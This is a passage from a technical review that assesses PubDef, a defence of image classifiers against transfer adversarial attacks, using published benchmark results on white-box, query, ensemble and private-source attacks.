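4. **How much clean accuracy did the defence give up?** The right comparison is an undefended model with the same architecture. *VanillaBench* cautions that leaderboard averages mix the effect of adversarial training with differences between architectures. PubDef lost 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on ImageNet, but 5.3 on CIFAR-100. To separate clean errors from successful attacks, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, count only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. They also recommend a budget of 4/255, because at the common budget of 16/255 the distortion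 alone can lower accuracy.

5. **Did the attacker have source models trained like the target?** Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 models and found that attacks from adversarially trained sources transferred better than attacks from standard ones. Djilani and colleagues found that this depends on the target. Robust sources raised success rates against robust targets by about 6 points on average, but lowered them by 35 points against an undefended one. In the games that Fenaux and colleagues solved, letting the attacker choose a defended source multiplied the average loss of accuracy by 3.7 on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on ImageNet.

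PubDef's test includes 12 robust source models, but none was trained the way PubDef was. To test that case, a defender could train a second model from a different random start on the stored attack images, compute attacks on it, and use them against the first. For 50 epochs, the extra training would take about a fifth as long as ordinary adversarial training.

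## Attackers the training does not cover

PubDef trains on attacks that are each generated from a single public model, and its 88.6% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 assumes an attacker who generates attacks the same way. Other attackers may have the target's weights, query the target many times, combine several source models, or use a source model they trained privately.

### With the weights

Sitawarin and colleagues ran PGD directly against their own mixture-trained model and, with enough steps, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Ordinary adversarial training keeps up to 73.7% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10. So a network trained on a mixture of attacks resists certain perturbations, but others within the same budget still fool it on every image.

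The researchers recommend PubDef only where the model's weights can be kept secret. This rules out most software that runs on a customer's own device, since attackers can reverse-engineer it. The researchers cite earlier work on Google's phishing filter and Tesla's Autopilot as examples.

### With queries

The Square attack tries random square-shaped changes to an image and uses the model's confidence scores to decide which to keep. After 1,000 queries per image, these were the accuracies:

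| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.2% | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial training | 67.3% | 41.0% | 57.6% |
| PubDef | 8.8% | 0.3% | 32.3% |

On CIFAR-100, PubDef did slightly worse than no defence at all.

Sitawarin and colleagues then added an existing defence that puts random noise on every image before the model classifies it. The attack depends on small differences between scores, and noise makes those differences unreliable. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with the noise measured as a standard deviation on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

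| Noise | Model | Clean | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Undefended | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| 0 | Adversarial training | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| 0 | PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| 0.01 | Undefended | 92.0% | 71.0% | 53.2% |
| 0.01 | Adversarial training | 85.2% | 80.7% | 76.5% |
| 0.01 | PubDef | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| 0.02 | Undefended | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
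| 0.02 | Adversarial training | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| 0.02 | PubDef | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

The paper concludes that PubDef becomes the most robust model once noise is added. With 1,000 queries, this holds only at the larger noise level, where PubDef leads by 0.9 points. Adversarial training leads by the same margin at the smaller level. Both gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance.

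Most of the protection comes from the noise, which raises even the undefended network's accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 66.2%. At the larger noise level, PubDef loses 7.2 points of clean accuracy and adversarial training loses 0.3, so PubDef's lead in clean accuracy shrinks from 10.8 points to 3.9. PubDef's 88.6% accuracy under transfer attacks is for the model without noise. The noisy version gets only 88.9% of clean images right, so it will probably score lower under those attacks.

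An attacker who knows about the noise can submit each image several times and average the scores. This uses up queries, so noise works best with a strict query limit.

A company can also hide the scores and return only the label. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the smallest change that a label-only attack could find in 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the average was about 7 out of 255 for the undefended network, 12 for PubDef and 39 for adversarial training. PubDef's average is above the usual budget of 8, but many individual images could still fall below it.

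Some attacks combine source models with queries, and PubDef's tests include none of them. Djilani and colleagues tried two such attacks on ImageNet. The attacks fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 81% and 90% of images, but an adversarially trained one on only 3% and 4%. Their success rate against PubDef could be anywhere between these results.

### Several public models at once

An attacker can also look for one perturbation that fools several source models at once. PubDef's attacker could do this, since it requires no training or queries, but each of the 264 attack strategies uses only one source model.

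Sitawarin and colleagues built three ensembles, each with one source model from each of the four groups, and averaged the models' outputs before computing the attack. They ran all 11 algorithms on each ensemble. The most damaging of these 33 attacks left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 88.6% under the best single-source attack. They left more sophisticated ensemble attacks to future work.

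In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced the computing time and memory that large ensembles need. Earlier attacks typically used fewer than five models, the same ones at every step, because each model adds to both. The new attack draws a new small set of models at each step. With four models per step and ten steps, it can use most of a list of 20 while needing only about as much time and memory as a four-model ensemble.

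These are success rates for a momentum attack on ImageNet. Two of the eight targets used ensemble adversarial training, the older method of training on attacks from fixed models, which makes them close relatives of PubDef:

| Target | Same four models | Four drawn at each step | All 20 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight targets | 72.6% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training | 78.3% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
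| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 69.1% | 89.6% | 95.2% |

Drawing new models at each step raised average success by 8.5 points across eight base attacks. The momentum version took under six minutes to alter 1,000 images.

This result counts against training on attacks from fixed models in general, but it doesn't settle the question for PubDef. The two related defenses date from 2018 and were trained on weak single-step attacks, whereas PubDef trains on PGD and includes robust source models. The perturbation budget was also 16/255, four times the RobustBench standard for ImageNet.

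The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, at the same large budget, suggests that how much an attacker gains from more source models depends heavily on the type of defence. Going from one source model to four raised a momentum attack's success rate from 28.1% to 65.3% against an undefended Swin transformer and from 17.9% to 63.0% against a defence that removes noise from images, but only from 40.6% to 43.4% against an adversarially trained network. PubDef has the clean accuracy of an undefended network and some of the resistance of a robust one, so neither result can safely be assumed to apply to it.

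A new test of PubDef would settle this, but Yang and colleagues cite PubDef without attacking it, and the 2026 benchmark doesn't include it among its five defences. A good test would draw its source models from a long list that includes robust ones, since Yang and colleagues used only normally trained models.

### Private source models

Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined attacker with enough money could train a private source model and might use it to get past PubDef. The attacker would need a suitable training set, and could pay people to label it or use the target model's outputs as labels. Query monitoring that detects long runs of near-identical images would probably miss the second method, because every image is different.

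Fine-tuning a public model takes less compute than training one from scratch, and it can make attacks computed on that model much more successful. In the 2026 benchmark, an ordinary momentum attack computed on ResNet-50 succeeded 38.3% of the time, averaged over 13 targets. DRA, an attack that first fine-tunes the source model so that its gradients better match the distribution of real images, succeeded 86.4% of the time. Against the adversarially trained target, the momentum attack succeeded 40.6% of the time and DRA 70.8%. None of PubDef's 11 algorithms changes the source model's weights, so its test doesn't measure how well the defense resists such attacks.

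Fine-tuning the source model doesn't always help the attacker. Fenaux and colleagues tested LGV, which continues training the source model at a high learning rate. When they started from a defended CIFAR-10 model, LGV was by far the best attack on undefended targets but mediocre against defended ones. They suspect the extra training reduces the source model's robustness.

PubDef's assumption that attackers can't train a model is most plausible when the defender is a company with private data. It doesn't hold for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because anyone can download their training sets.

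### Attacks computed on defended models

The source model's defences also affect how well an attack transfers. Fenaux and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with nine attacks, 181 models and the standard RobustBench budgets. They used 18 models as sources and the other 163 as targets, so no model faced an attack computed on itself.

The table shows how many points of accuracy the targets lost, averaged over the nine attacks. The defended source is the one with median robustness:

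| | CIFAR-10, undefended source | CIFAR-10, defended source | ImageNet, undefended source | ImageNet, defended source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended target | 71.4 | 20.9 | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| Defended target | 2.5 | 9.0 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Attacks worked better when the source model matched the target, with both defended or both undefended. A few attacks, mainly the two weakest, did not follow this pattern, but it was especially strong for the more effective ones. One attack lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 models by 3.4 points when it was crafted on an undefended source model and by 17.2 points when it was crafted on a defended one.

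The attacker doesn't seem to need a particularly robust source model. Fenaux and colleagues took ten defended CIFAR-10 models, spread evenly from least to most robust, and found no consistent link between a model's robustness and how well attacks built on it transferred. The correlations lay between −0.5 and 0.5, but with only ten models, the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

Most earlier benchmarks generated attacks only from undefended source models, which made defended models look safer than they are. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended source lowered the average accuracy of defended models by 4.6 points, to 83.1%, while the best attack from a defended source lowered it by 17.2 points, to 70.5%.

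This criticism mostly doesn't apply to PubDef, because half of the source models used to test it are robust. Sitawarin and colleagues noticed the same effect, with models trained on per-pixel attacks being the most dangerous sources, especially on CIFAR-100.

#### Does a robust source help against every target?

Awad and colleagues reported in December 2025 that it does. They computed attacks on eight source models and tried them on 16 larger ImageNet models. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so low numbers are good for the attacker:

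| | Adversarially trained target | Standard target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained source | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard source | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The left column is consistent with the findings of Fenaux and colleagues, but the right column isn't. Djilani and colleagues also found that robust sources did worse against an undefended target.

The perturbation budget probably explains why the two ImageNet studies disagree with Awad and colleagues, who used 16/255 while both studies used 4/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues published results at both budgets in July 2026. At 16/255, plain PGD computed on a robust Swin transformer fooled undefended classifiers 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% when computed on an undefended ResNet-50. At 4/255, PGD computed on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an undefended one only 5.6% of the time. A robust source therefore seems to be a good general-purpose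 choice only when the attacker can make large changes, while matching the source to the target matters more at small budgets.

### What disclosing a defence costs

If attackers gain by matching the target, a defender might want to hide whether the model has any defence. Fenaux and colleagues estimated the value of this secrecy by comparing their original game, in which neither side sees the other's choice, with one in which the defender announces a choice and the attacker responds.

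For a fixed attack, disclosure increased the attacker's expected success in 11 of 18 cases. The increases ranged from 0.05 to 1.04 points on CIFAR-10 and from 0.02 to 0.64 on ImageNet. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the increase was at most 0.18 points.

The direction of this result was predictable, since committing first to one type of model can't help the defender. A defender who announced only the probabilities of using each type would lose nothing, so the measured loss comes from giving up randomisation, and it is tiny.

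In these games, the attacker also learns only whether a defence exists. Publishing PubDef's list of source models would tell an attacker much more. That shouldn't lower PubDef's accuracy against the 264 strategies, because its 88.6% score assumes the attacker picks the most damaging one, but it could help an attacker design a new strategy.

### Weaknesses shared within a family

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that defences with similar aims have similar weaknesses, so breaking a public defence endangers private systems of the same kind. When they mapped the pixels each classifier is sensitive to, the maps of robust classifiers overlapped, even across different architectures, while those of undefended classifiers had almost nothing in common.

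Attacks transferred from another model are still only a modest practical danger to adversarially trained classifiers. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, PGD examples computed on one robust ImageNet classifier fooled a different one 5.8% of the time on average. With white-box access to the target, PGD succeeded 14% to 42% of the time, depending on the classifier.

The danger is much greater for purifiers, which clean up an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. The researchers computed attacks through one purifier and tried them on eight others, ranging from simple blurring to diffusion models. The average success rate against these eight was 79.5%, compared with about 16% for ordinary PGD, which ignores the purifier. The reported average of 80.4% also includes a classifier with no purifier.

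Every system in the purifier experiment used the same classifier, and the attacker had a copy of it. A company that keeps its classifier private should be safer than the systems tested. But the shared classifier can't fully explain the attacks' success, because attacks computed through a simple blurring filter fooled most of the diffusion purifiers less than 20% of the time.

A defender also gains less by randomising among models that share weaknesses. Before relying on a random mixture, the defender should check how often a single image fools several of its models.

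### When a mixture-trained model becomes public

If a company publishes its own PubDef model, everyone has white-box access to it, and the model's accuracy under attack drops to zero. If someone else publishes a model trained in the same way, the company's weights are still secret, but attackers now have a source model that closely resembles the target. None of the 24 source models used to test PubDef resembles the target that closely.

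How much damage would such a sibling do? A rough answer depends on how much of the white-box damage carries over from one model to the other. White-box PGD takes PubDef from 96.1% to zero on CIFAR-10, so the calculation is simple:

| Share of white-box damage that carries over | PubDef's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8% | 88% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 62% | 37% |
| 90% | 10% |

At about 8%, the sibling matches the worst of the 264 attacks. Above about 28%, PubDef scores below the 68.8% that ordinary adversarial training achieved under public transfer attacks.

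The other rows are close to measured cases. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' results imply shares of roughly 10% to 32% between robust classifiers with different architectures. The 62% comes from the separately trained copy in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 experiment. The highest share comes from two image encoders with the same architecture and similar adversarial training, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues used in systems that answer questions about pictures. Attacks computed on one encoder fooled the system using the other 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for a white-box attack.

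All of these were robust models, and PubDef may behave differently. Its white-box weaknesses could be specific to each training run, in which case attacks made on one PubDef model would rarely work on another. A defender should test this before relying on the 88.6%.

An attacker with a training set can train a sibling rather than wait for someone to publish one. Sitawarin and colleagues have released their code, and training takes little compute, which appeals to defenders but also helps this attacker.

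Other defenders can respond to a published sibling by adding it to their source models and training again. But the new models may also become public, and the list of source models keeps growing. If each generation trains on attacks from the one before, the process starts to resemble ordinary adversarial training, and the clean accuracy that PubDef preserves might fall. Sitawarin and colleagues describe a related failure, in which the network is trained to resist every perturbation within the budget and ends up no better than an adversarially trained one.

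A company that wants to publish one model and deploy another privately should make the two as different as possible. An ordinary adversarially trained model is safer to release because PubDef already trains on attacks generated from such models. Old versions of the deployed model should also stay private, since they are closely related to it.
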